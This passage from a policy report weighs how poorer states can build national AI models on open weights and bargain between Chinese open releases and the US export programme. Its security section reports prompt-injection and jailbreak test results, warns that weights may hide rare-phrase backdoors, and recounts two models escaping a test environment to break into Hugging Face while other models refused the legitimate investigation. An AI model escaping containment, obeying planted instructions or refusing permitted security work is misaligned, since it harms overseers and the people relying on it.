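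Available compute here includes rented hosting that the law allows. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) cites a figure of 27% for internet use in low-income countries, so a low-income country of 12 million people would have 3.24 million online. If it has enough money and staff but compute for only two million users, compute is the constraint. More chips would help until the service reaches the other 1.24 million people online. After that, the country needs more internet connections, and an access bargain that offered compute for five million users would leave over a third of it idle.

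Most of these numbers are hard to get. Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024) found that few leaders know what compute their country has or will need. Brookings (2026) recommends mapping a country's dependencies one layer at a time, from energy and chips up to applications and talent. This is a good way to start, but a list of weaknesses doesn't reveal which one to fix first. A few cheap tests can do that:

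- Give several offices free hosted access to K3.1 Pro for three months. If people use up their allowance, money or compute was holding them back. If they hardly touch it, more chips won't help.
- Look at how busy the country's existing AI chips are. A long queue suggests a shortage of chips, while idle chips suggest a shortage of skilled staff, reliable power or demand.
- Ask three hosting companies for a price and a starting date. If they can start within weeks, the state's problem is the budget, or the foreign currency to pay the bill.
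- Ask the ministry's lawyers which data may leave the country. If the answer is none, find out whether the rule comes from a statute or only from habit, because a change to the rule might be worth as much as a new data centre.

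## Building national models on open weights

A country that can run a free model can also train it further on its own languages and documents. The resulting national model can serve people whose languages the big developers neglect. It also leaves the state better off if it refuses an access bargain, and even a small ministry could afford the training.

### From a free model to a national one

AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme, makes SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) documents two of them, with 30 billion and 120 billion parameters, in unusual detail. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller project by Sunbird AI in Uganda, which has about 40 languages.

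A country building a national model starts by choosing a base, the free model it will adapt. AI Singapore chose Nemotron 3, from the American chip company NVIDIA, and Sunbird AI chose Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The base's licence matters as well as its quality, because the terms usually extend to adapted versions. Some licences now exclude whole countries. *중국 AI에 내준 안방…한국 이용 제한 현실로* (김, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Chinese company Baidu released Ernie 5.5 Flash Base on terms that rule out its use in South Korea, the EU and the UK. The exclusion covers adapted models and the text they produce. Later that month, Baidu released the similarly named Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows almost any use. A ministry therefore has to check the licence of the exact version it downloads.

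The developer then has to decide whether to extend the base model's vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens the model uses to split up text. If the list has few Tamil or Khmer tokens, the model breaks each word into many short fragments. Developers can add tokens, but they have to train new weights for each one. AI Singapore kept Nemotron's vocabulary, so the 30-billion-parameter model needs about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as an earlier SEA-LION model did. If a host charged by the token, a page of Tamil would cost about five times as much to process as with the earlier model.

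Continued training works like the original training, but with much less text. Sunbird AI had trouble finding enough text. The team scanned out-of-print books, transcribed over 500 hours of talk shows from a local radio station, and machine-translated English sentences into languages with little written material. This produced about a billion characters, or 0.75 billion after the team removed duplicates and other clutter. AI Singapore had far more text, and mixed in mathematics, science and code so that the model wouldn't lose its existing skills.

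At this stage, the model may continue a text in Luganda but not reliably follow a request in the language. *Instruction tuning* trains it on examples of requests and good answers. Sunbird AI used 2,347 translation examples and 726 general ones. The model still got stuck in loops and invented facts, so the team trained it again on pairs of better and worse answers. AI Singapore also used a larger NVIDIA model as a teacher. The new model generated an answer, the teacher scored each token, and training made the new model more likely to produce the tokens the teacher scored highly.

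To test Sunflower, professional translators put 100 everyday sentences into each of 31 Ugandan languages, and volunteers tried to make the model fail. The volunteers found that it didn't understand slang and sometimes replied in the wrong language. A question in Dopadhola, for example, might get an answer in the related language Acholi.

Finally, someone has to host the model. An adapted model needs about as much hardware as its base, and most national models are far smaller than Kimi K3. AI Singapore's larger model would take up 60 GB at 4 bits per parameter and fit on a single H100 chip.

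### Compute is the cheap part

The table shows how much compute AI Singapore used. The prices assume $3 per chip-hour, and the number of chips used for instruction tuning varied during the run, so the totals are approximate.

| | 30-billion-parameter model | 120-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Text for continued training | 150 billion tokens | 33.5 billion tokens |
| Continued training | 32 H200 chips for 114 hours | 32 H200 chips for 187 hours |
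| Instruction tuning | 72 H200 chips for 12 hours | 112 H200 chips for 24 hours |
| Total | 4,500 chip-hours | 8,700 chip-hours |
| Cost at $3 an hour | $14,000 | $26,000 |

These figures leave out failed experiments, data collection and salaries. Ten engineers at $100,000 each would cost $1 million a year, about 25 times as much as both runs together. Sunbird AI used even less compute. Continued training of its larger model took about 8 hours on eight H200 chips, which would cost about $200.

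Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America and the Caribbean, was a bigger undertaking. Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, coordinated more than 60 institutions, and the model cost $550,000 to develop, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. Florez (2026), in *Latam GPT*, reports that it has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took 1.26 × 10²³ operations, about 50 times as many as the continued training of AI Singapore's larger SEA-LION model. Much of the difference comes from the choice of base model, because Latam-GPT uses all of its parameters for every token, while the larger SEA-LION model uses only 12 billion of its 120 billion.

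### Gains over the base

Adaptation helps most in languages the base model handles badly. Akera and colleagues measured translation with chrF, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the output matches a human translation. Averaged over 31 languages and both directions, the base model, Qwen 3, scored 0.19 and the adapted model, Sunflower, scored 0.40. Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 0.35, and Sunflower beat all the models tested in 24 of the languages. Guaranteed access to Gemini 2.5 Pro would therefore have been worth nothing to Uganda for translation in most of these languages. Newer closed models may have caught up.

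Sunflower did much worse on general knowledge. On multiple-choice questions in Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili, it raised Qwen 3's score from 28% to 42%, but GPT-4o scored 65%. Training a model on a billion characters of local text can teach it a language without teaching it much science or history.

On SEA-HELM, a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, AI Singapore's larger model averaged 63.4, compared with 49.3 for the base model it was built on. The score rose from 5 to 31 in Burmese and from 22 to 56 in Tamil, but only from 71 to 73 in Indonesian, which the base model already handled well. The smaller model improved from 46.9 to 51.6 overall but got worse at some things, such as knowledge in Vietnamese, where its score fell from 63 to 56. AI Singapore hosts the SEA-HELM leaderboard, and its paper compares the new models only with NVIDIA's, so these results don't show whether a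 Thai ministry would do better with SEA-LION or with an unadapted Qwen model.

CENIA released Latam-GPT's weights in June 2026 without any benchmark results, according to *Local Knowledge at a Price*, a blog post by a language-model researcher. The model was built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which was almost two years old by then. *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*, another post by the same researcher, argues that the fair comparison is with models of similar or smaller size, including the newer Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B, which have less than half as many parameters. A slow project risks adapting a model that a newer, smaller free one has already surpassed.

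South Korea has tried to avoid building on foreign models altogether. Its government has spent about 200 billion won ($151 million) on a contest to develop sovereign models. *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models* (Moon, 2026) reports that the organisers eliminated Naver Cloud for using Qwen components, which broke the rules on technological independence. Four teams were still competing at the start of August, according to *Dopamo’s 4th Round* (Kim and Yoon, 2026), and three remain: LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage.

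The contest's second-round models have 250 to 750 billion parameters, and an industry association warns that small firms may be unable to run models that large. The government aims to match Chinese open-weight models. DIGITIMES reported that Qwen models at one point held the top four places on South Korea's own K-AI Leaderboard. If the contest succeeds, the country will have paid mainly for insurance against losing access to models that are now free.

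| Project | Base | Measured gain over the base |
|---|---|---|
| Sunflower, Uganda | Qwen 3 (Alibaba); Gemma (Google) for newer work | Translation score up from 0.19 to 0.40 |
| SEA-LION v4.8, Singapore, larger model | Nemotron 3 (NVIDIA) | Regional score up from 49.3 to 63.4 |
| Latam-GPT, led by Chile | Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | None published at release |
| Naver Cloud's contest entry, South Korea | Disputed, because it used Qwen components | No clear base to compare with |
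| LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, South Korea | None; the contest requires independent models | Not applicable |

### Half of South Korea's new adaptations

Sovereign models make up only a small part of South Korean developers' work. On 16 October 2026, the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea published a study by Choi Seong-jin, a business professor at Hanyang University, on how people in South Korea use Chinese AI. Choi examined 7,939 adapted language models that 1,993 South Korean accounts had published on Hugging Face (이, 2026, *국내 AI 파생 모델 절반이 중국산…알리바바 '큐원'에 편중*). Of the 1,845 published from January to August 2026, 49.3% were built on Chinese models, 35.9% on American ones and 14.9% on South Korean ones.

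The Chinese share rose from 1.2% in 2023 to 7.2% in 2024 and 22% in 2025. Almost all of it is Qwen, with 864 of the 1,845 models, while DeepSeek has only 19. Choi attributes Qwen's popularity to its range of sizes, its support for many languages and its good development tools.

News reports have sometimes overstated this result. The headline of Lee (2026), *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*, refers to services, but Choi counted published models. That count gives a student's experiment the same weight as a bank's chatbot and leaves out models that companies keep private. In the same study, none of 102 small and medium-sized firms said they used Chinese AI services. A Chinese expert quoted in 李 and 唐 (2026), *韩智库报告：今年1至8月，韩国近半新AI模型基于中国基模*, also warns that the share doesn't mean half of South Korean firms have put Chinese AI into commercial use.

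The survey may understate use, though, since managers don't always know what their products contain. An official at a South Korean start-up told Moon that the company mainly used Qwen and DeepSeek for its busiest services. In October, a member of parliament pointed out that even the government's shared AI platform for civil servants included a model from a Beijing institute. The science minister promised to replace that model with one from the sovereign programme.

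The count is good evidence that developers in a rich country with its own AI industry now start from Chinese models more often than from any others, but only weak evidence of how much the economy depends on those models.

### Sovereignty or dependence?

Some people regard an adapted model as real sovereignty. Marca Chile, the country's official promotion site, made this claim for Latam-GPT in *Latin America now has its first artificial intelligence model* (2026). According to *全球媒体聚焦* (2026), a summary by the Chinese state outlet 国际在线, African developers interviewed by the *New York Times* compared using a Chinese open model to owning a house, and using a closed American one to renting. The outlet has an obvious interest in this comparison, but the reasoning is sound. Sunbird AI can keep running Sunflower whatever Alibaba does, and users' questions can stay in Uganda if the model runs there.

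A state that relies on closed models can lose access to them. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) argue in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* that access to frontier models depends on the decisions of Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government, and cite the temporary American ban on Fable 5.

Critics see building on open weights as another form of dependence. Brookings' *Latam GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* warns of "hidden dependencies", since an adapted model inherits its base's vocabulary and cultural biases. SEA-LION's trouble with Tamil is a clear example. Gomes defends open weights as one of the most viable routes to sovereign AI for poorer countries, but adds that running someone else's model cheaply doesn't give a country the capacity to train one. Choi's study warns that developers could suffer if a supplier changed its licence or stopped publishing new models. South Korea's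 science minister said in July that Chinese companies might close their models once they had achieved their aims.

National models do depend on the supply of free models, but much less on any one supplier. SEA-LION has already changed base models several times. Version 3 used Llama and Gemma, according to *SEA-LION* (2025). Version 4 used Gemma and Qwen, according to *OpenSeal* (2026), and version 4.8 uses Nemotron. Munga explains in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (2026) that Sunbird AI has turned to Gemma for newer work because Gemma's small models need less compute, fit on phones and can handle speech. When a project changes base models, the new training run can cost less than a car, and the project keeps its text collection, tests and staff.

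If every developer stopped publishing weights, switching to another developer wouldn't help. A country could still run and adapt the models it had, but frontier models would keep improving. At the earlier pace of about one point a month on Epoch AI's index, a gap of 6 points would grow to 30 in two years, slightly more than the difference between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro. A translation service could still do well with the older models, but a software exporter would struggle to compete.

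### The effect on a negotiation

In the earlier example, the imaginary state with ample chips would gain $3 billion a year from frontier AI and 85% as much from a free model. It refused the offer because signing would have left it $50 million a year worse off. Suppose a national model raises the 85% to 87%, mainly through better service in local languages. The state's outside option would then be worth $60 million a year more, so the giver would have to add $110 million a year to the offer. The state might spend only $1 million or $2 million a year on the national model.

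A state with chips for only 30% of its demand would gain $18 million a year from the same improvement, and would still want to sign an agreement for guaranteed access. National models therefore mainly strengthen the position of countries that already have compute.

They also make a country more sensitive to an agreement's fine print. A government with a national model would probably want the agreement to leave several things alone:

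- **Weights it already has.** It would want to keep using them wherever they came from. A rule against models from non-member countries could force Uganda to retire Sunflower.
- **Further training.** Any limit on compute should count only the new training. Suppose an agreement capped training at 10²⁴ operations. Latam-GPT's adaptation used about an eighth of that. But if the cap included the base's original training, anyone who adapted Kimi K2.5 for an afternoon would break it, because Moonshot had already used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Negotiators will still want some limits on modification, since Gomes cites research in which ten training examples were enough to undermine a model's safeguards.
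- **Learning from stronger models.** AI Singapore needed a larger free model as a teacher, so a broad ban on distillation could block this kind of work.
- **Sharing the results.** Neighbouring countries often share languages, and a small country may be able to afford a national model only if others help to build it.
- **Future free releases.** This is the hardest to secure, because the country can't oblige foreign developers to keep publishing, and an agreement might ask them to stop.

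## Comparing Chinese open releases with conditional Western offers

A ministry can download an open Chinese model without signing anything, but it then has to find the hardware to run it. The main Western offer, an American export programme, includes both hardware and models but comes with conditions. Many states can use parts of both, though only some can use one to negotiate better terms on the other.

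### What a ministry gets from China

China mainly offers model files. A ministry can download Kimi K3.1 Pro or one of Alibaba's published Qwen models for free, run it on any machine and keep citizens' data in the country. The licence is the only contract, but it is worth having a lawyer review it, because Moonshot sets terms for large hosting companies and Baidu excludes whole countries from using one model.

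The Chinese state has built a diplomatic programme around these releases. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July and promised to provide AI as an "international public good". *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (Guangming Online, 2026), reprinted from the state news agency Xinhua, adds that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization.

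At the September summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, Xi proposed an open-source AI community. It would promote cooperation on language models, applications and technical training, according to CKGSB Knowledge's *China's AI push to the Global South* (2026). A finance ministry shouldn't assign the proposal much value until it knows who will pay for it.

The Chinese state's practical help is fairly small so far. China has promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, or about eight a year for each country if 130 shared them equally. It also plans to extend its Mazu weather-warning system to 30 countries. In Djibouti, an upgrade in July refined the forecast grid from 9 kilometres to 3.

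Help from companies may matter more. In August, the *New York Times* reported on AI developers in Kenya, Uganda and other African countries. According to Chinese state radio's summary of that report, Chinese companies give developers free computing credits and hands-on engineering help, while many developers said American AI companies offered almost no local service. The credits help developers get started, but a ministry that builds a service on them should budget for computing after they run out.

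### Why China gives models away

The companies have commercial reasons to release their models openly. Brookings lists ways that open-weight developers make money, including adapting models for particular customers, hosting them and selling agents. Releasing a model for free advertises these services. It probably also helps companies that are short of chips, since other people then supply the compute.

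The Chinese state has broader aims. Lim and Wen note that the openness of Chinese models suits Xi's message, though the models were not necessarily made open for geopolitical reasons. They also quote a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster as saying that China wanted to explore "another order" built on open-source AI. Countries that rely on Chinese technology may be more willing to accept Chinese views on how to govern it.

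*How China-Africa Relations Are Shaping the Geopolitics of AI* (Ninsiima, 2026) discusses Chinese open models alongside China's interest in African minerals and its investment in digital infrastructure. China is also Africa's largest bilateral creditor, so a government that owes it money may already have political obligations to it, even though the model weights come without political conditions.

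### What a ministry gets from the United States

The American programme dates from an executive order of July 2025. The order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), is meant to spread American AI and standards and to make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries. Groups of companies assemble five-layer packages: hardware and cloud services, data systems, models, security, and applications for fields such as health or farming. US officials then promote the packages abroad.

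The government can also support a sale with loans, guarantees, equity or political risk insurance. The Export-Import Bank, the US export credit agency, launched an initiative called ExportAI in May 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury. For a country short of chips, help paying for them is probably the most valuable part of the offer. But selection for the programme guarantees neither financing nor an export licence, according to the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A finance minister can't budget for the support until a particular deal is approved.

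The call's conditions mostly concern who supplies the package:

- American content should normally make up at least 51% of the value of the hardware.
- The owner of each model must normally be at least 51% American-owned. An open-weight model from an allied country can qualify if an American company deploys and supports it.
- Companies from "countries of concern", including China, can't be members, subcontractors or local partners.
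- No package may contain an open-weight model from a Chinese developer.

In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the models or most of the hardware, but only for its own country. This helps states that already have a strong AI company.

The call doesn't require the buyer to limit its own AI development, so the programme is not an access bargain. The call also doesn't stop a buyer from running Qwen on other machines. Individual contracts may be stricter. IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* quotes the White House's AI Action Plan, which calls for deals to meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards".

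Companies submitted 78 applications to the export program, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). That was three times as many as officials had expected, and they worried about having too few staff, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). In November, the department chose the first 33 groups, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI.

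The first selections came almost 16 months after the order. In that time, Moonshot alone published the weights of Kimi K2.5, K2.6, K3 and K3.1 Pro. In March, Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) had already described the rollout as delayed and sometimes confused. Selection only lists a package for foreign buyers, so the 33 groups may not have sold anything through the programme yet.

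Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. A ministry can apply this criticism by asking what the package adds to what the ministry could buy directly from the same companies. A cheap loan or a faster chip licence would count, but not a subscription to a model already on sale.

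Size is another problem. IFP, an American think tank, warned that packages on the scale of a data centre would exclude many developing countries, which may need something smaller. The next phase of the programme should help, because since 30 November companies have been able to apply for support for a single deal without offering all five layers.

### American models without conditions

The programme also competes with American companies that publish weights. A government that distrusts Chinese developers can download Amazon's Ergo, NVIDIA's Nemotron or Google's Gemma without US government approval. A package therefore needs to include a closed frontier model, or help with chips and money, to offer much more than a state can get by itself.

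| | Chinese open weights | American export package | American open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Free, but the state pays for compute | Commercial, perhaps with a federal loan or guarantee | Free, but the state pays for compute |
| Conditions | Licence terms | Contract, export controls and security requirements | Licence terms |
| Support | Some credits, training and engineering help | Suppliers cover all five layers | Varies by developer and host |
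| Hosting and data | The state chooses | Depends on the contract | The state chooses |
| Political strings | None on the weights, but perhaps on loans or infrastructure | No Chinese suppliers in the package | None on the weights |
| If relations sour | Downloaded weights keep working, but credits and help may stop | Hosted services, updates and new chips may stop | Downloaded weights keep working |

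The options in the first two columns compete less than they appear to. A package may be the easiest way to finance the compute needed to run free weights. A state could buy American chips and run a Chinese model on them, if its contract allows this.

### Downloads and real use

Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over a year, the largest share of any country, according to Guangming Online's July report. Munga adds that developers have published more than 150,000 models derived from Qwen there, compared with 83,000 from Google's models.

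Download counts don't measure how many people use the models. Chinese state media put total downloads of Chinese open-weight models at more than 10 billion, which is more than one for every person on Earth. Automated systems that fetch the same files repeatedly probably explain much of this. But the count also misses people who use the models through hosting companies.

The amount of text that models process is a better guide, and Chinese models also lead OpenRouter's rankings. But OpenRouter's customers are developers who compare prices, and they may choose differently from a ministry or a bank.

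Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026) describes JibuDocs, a Kenyan tool that turns paper legal records into searchable databases. Its founder, Sentai Simons, adapted a Chinese model using about a million legal files and spent around $25,000 on development and maintenance. Simons estimates that using Anthropic's Claude would have cost more than $1 million.

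That estimate, which comes to over a dollar per file, looks high. Kimi K3 cost about $3 per million input tokens, a third of the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Guangming Online. At Fable 5's price, a dollar would cover roughly 110,000 input tokens, or around 200 pages. The estimate may be right if the files are very long or it includes years of use. A fairer comparison would be with an American open-weight model, which Simons could also have adapted cheaply.

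Xinhua also reports on Curacel, a Nigerian company that processes insurance claims. Curacel found that Z.ai's GLM models gave comparable results at lower cost for high-volume work such as extracting data and answering customers. It uses them alongside Western models.

Ernest Mwebaze, who developed the Ugandan model Sunflower, gave a similar account. He tested Chinese and American models and chose Qwen because it handled Ugandan languages better, cost less and was easier to adapt. The project later switched to Gemma, which Munga sees as evidence that African developers are choosing what China offers and might choose differently if American companies offered something better.

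Money also affects the choice. African start-ups are building on Chinese models as American private capital leaves the continent, according to Lexi Novitske of the investment firm Norrsken22 (McLeod, 2026, *Africa's start-ups are building on Chinese AI*). A start-up with less funding has more reason to avoid paying for every request.

Xinhua has an obvious interest in reporting success stories, and a handful of projects can't show how common such successes are. But Munga, who writes for an American think tank, agrees that cost matters more than origin, and the Ukrainian outlet Texty also stresses low cost and flexibility in its summary of the *New York Times* report. There is therefore decent evidence that Chinese models attract African developers, but much weaker evidence that African governments depend on them.

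### Will China keep publishing?

A ministry can keep the weights it has downloaded, but access to future models is less certain, because either the companies or the Chinese government could restrict them.

In mid-November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Alibaba claimed that the model rivals those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The decision does not necessarily mark a change in policy, because Alibaba had also kept earlier Max models closed while publishing other Qwen models. But in July it had promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, so some governments may have hoped it would publish those of its next flagship too.

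How a closed Alibaba flagship affects a state depends on which models the state uses. Sunflower runs on a small Qwen model, so a closed flagship doesn't affect it as long as Alibaba keeps publishing small models. A software exporter that wants the best free model would have to rely more on Moonshot, which published Kimi K3.1 Pro less than two weeks before Qwen4-Max came out. If more companies follow Alibaba, states that want the best free model will depend more on whether each remaining company keeps publishing its own.

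The Chinese government could also slow releases. On 16 October, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

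The exemption protects only models that are already public, so the first release of a new model might need a licence if the model used a listed technology. Beijing could approve nearly every application and still gain the power to hold back a particular model. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

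The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. If the final rules keep this distinction, a Chinese company might find it easier to sell hosted access to a foreign ministry than to install its newest model in the ministry's data centre. The Chinese offer would then be more like the American one, because the company could cut off the ministry's access.

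Even a small chance that new releases stop can change whether a state should sign. Take the earlier state with ample chips, which would lose $50 million a year by signing if releases continued. Suppose frontier AI is worth $3 billion a year to that state, and that an end to new releases would cut the share of this value its free model provides from 85% to 70% over the life of the agreement. If releases did stop, signing would leave the state $400 million a year better off, so it should sign if it thinks the chance of a stop is more than about 11%.

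This assumes that the state has to decide now. If it could sign later on the same terms, it would do better to wait and see whether the releases stop. A giver that wants early signatures may therefore need to set a deadline or offer better terms to the first states to join.

### Censorship, security and weak safeguards

A Chinese chatbot app sends users' questions to the company that runs it. A ministry that downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own properly secured servers can keep the questions on those servers, but the model's own behaviour is a concern in both cases.

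The best-known test is now old: in September 2025, the US government's CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. This matters for a school tutor or a public information service, but hardly at all for a program that sorts invoices.

Users can retrain open-weight models to change how they answer political questions. In early 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions on topics where the original avoided answering or repeated official Chinese positions. A ministry could do the same, but it would have to know which topics to test, including local ones that an American company wouldn't think of. It could start with any territorial disputes with China.

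CAISI also tested whether hidden instructions, such as text planted in an email, could make an AI agent abandon its task and do something harmful. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on American frontier models. That is a serious weakness in an agent with access to government email. A ministry can't infer much from this result about Kimi K3.1 Pro, which a different company released more than a year later, so it should run a similar test itself.

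Deliberate sabotage is harder to rule out, because people can't read open weights line by line as they can ordinary software. They can test the weights as much as they like, but tests could miss a model that misbehaves only when it sees a rare phrase. Brookings is therefore only partly convincing when it argues that open models are easier to evaluate than closed ones because anyone can examine them, and that calls to restrict Chinese models offer little or no evidence of a threat to national security. A closed American model could hide the same behavior, and a foreign government can examine it even less.

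In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. A public service using such a model would need to add its own filters. Those filters wouldn't protect the country from outsiders who misuse the same weights, but neither would refusing to use the model.

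Strict safeguards can also block legitimate security work. According to Brookings, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried Claude Opus and Claude Fable for the investigation, but they refused much of the work because it looked like hacking. A version of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did help. A national cyber team might reasonably keep a free model for such emergencies even if it normally uses a closed one.

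These concerns justify testing and some extra spending, and they may rule out Chinese models for a few sensitive jobs. But a state that declined a Western offer could still use free models, because it could choose an American open-weight model instead of a Chinese one. On Raschka's December figures, that would put it about three months further behind.

### Which states can use one offer against the other

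A state can use the rivalry to bargain if both sides want its business and it could plausibly give that business to either. Threatening to download Qwen gives it little leverage, because anyone can do so and still buy American chips. Threatening to have a Chinese company build the national data centre is stronger, since such a contract could shut out American suppliers for years.

The American programme's call for proposals favours markets where the US government can influence a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. A government with a serious Chinese bid is therefore a more attractive target for American support than one that would buy American anyway.

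Rich buyers have the strongest bargaining position. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement to allow exports of American chips worth tens of billions of dollars. Few countries can place an order that large, and sellers have good reason to compete for those that can.

States with critical minerals can also bargain. The United States had signed more than 28 minerals agreements by July, according to IANS, and minerals are also among China's main interests in Africa. In August, the US State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, as PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports. A government with lithium or rare earths could ask for chips, loans or training in exchange, although a large debt to China would make it harder to refuse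 a Chinese bid.

Good engineers also help a state. Singapore's national AI programme has built on both Qwen and NVIDIA's Nemotron, so neither supplier can easily lock it in. Kenyan researchers recommend a similar approach, in which African governments build their own systems on Chinese models (Njaaga, *Kenya researchers push African ownership of Chinese AI models*).

Several middle-income countries have less freedom than they did before November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is a company headquartered in the United States. It also restricts chip exports to foreign data centres that supply a lot of compute to companies based in China. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or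 tighter chip controls. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The bureau says it is concerned that chips or computing power will reach Chinese companies. The rule's summary doesn't mention local firms that run Chinese models, so Brazil can probably still combine American chips with Qwen. Inviting a Chinese cloud company to rent space in Brazil's data centres would be riskier, though that move might have won Brazil a better American offer.

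Small, poor countries without minerals or a large market can't do much to play the US and China against each other, because neither needs their business. A short-staffed American programme will probably serve larger buyers first. Countries under a US arms embargo have little prospect of an American package, so they can't use one to get more from China. Both groups can still download models from either country.

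States with strong bargaining positions are the hardest to win over to an access bargain. Qatar could refuse one and still buy American chips as well as download free models, and the export programme doesn't require buyers to limit their own AI development. Washington would struggle to get a state to accept such limits in return for access while it was also willing to sell that state the hardware without them.

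## Listing what a signatory would give up

Most states would give up very little by promising not to train frontier models, because they couldn't train one anyway. Clauses about chips, existing models and withdrawal can require them to give up much more. How much depends on the exact wording and on what the state would otherwise have done.

The most detailed wording is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty draft by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They want to stop anyone from building AI that far surpasses humans until people know how to do it safely. The treaty would start with the United States and China and add other countries later. They acknowledge in the version published in July 2026 that the political will for this does not yet exist. *An international treaty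 to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a shorter draft that is stricter in some ways.

### What the drafts ask for

The MIRI draft would ban training any new model using more than 10²⁴ operations. Several models that are already free to download, such as Kimi K2.5, took more than that to train. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the developer would have to submit its code and data for review, and both an American and a Chinese inspector would have to approve the run in writing at the site. Scholefield and colleagues found that thresholds in other proposals range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations.

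The MIRI draft allows up to 10²³ operations of further training on models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. Most national models would fall well below this limit. The continued training of Singapore's larger SEA-LION model took about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, too few to need approval. Latam-GPT took 1.26 × 10²³, so its developers would have had to use about a fifth less text and would still have needed the two inspectors' approval.

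The MIRI draft has no clause against publishing weights, though one is less necessary because nobody could train a new model above the cap. Miotti would have states prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above 10²⁴ operations. "Transfer" would presumably cover publishing weights. "Possession and use" would cover a ministry that runs Kimi K2.5 on its own server, so even a country that has never trained a model would have to delete the best ones it has.

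The rules on chips also affect countries that only use AI. Under the MIRI draft, a state has 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips and move it into a declared facility. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab. The memory limit is 1,280 GB, and the smallest standard set-up for Kimi K3, one server with eight B300 chips, has up to 2,304 GB. A ministry running even one copy of K3 would therefore have to register the server, unless it used the compressed version that volunteers fitted onto eight H200 chips.

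Inspectors, cameras or power meters would continuously monitor registered clusters. If the treaty's technical agency couldn't verify what the chips were doing, the state would have to switch them off. The state would also have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. The agency could limit how fast chips exchange data, because training needs faster links than inference does. This limit could make large models expensive to run, since Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 chips for K3.

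The draft also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips, and members could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited parts. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members and would need permission to sell them other advanced chips. The permission requirement could matter to a country that packages chips for export. The certification scheme by Trager and colleagues goes further and restricts trade in AI products with uncertified states.

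The table gives a rough judgement of what a state gives up by making each promise. The rows on publishing and use follow Miotti's wording, the row on AI products follows Trager and colleagues, and the others follow the MIRI draft.

| Obligation | State that trains frontier models | State that adapts free models | State that only uses models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new models above 10²⁴ operations | Very high; its developers have to stop | Low, unless it plans a large model of its own | Almost none |
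| Further training capped at 10²³ operations | High; rules out major upgrades | Low; only the largest projects have to shrink | None directly |
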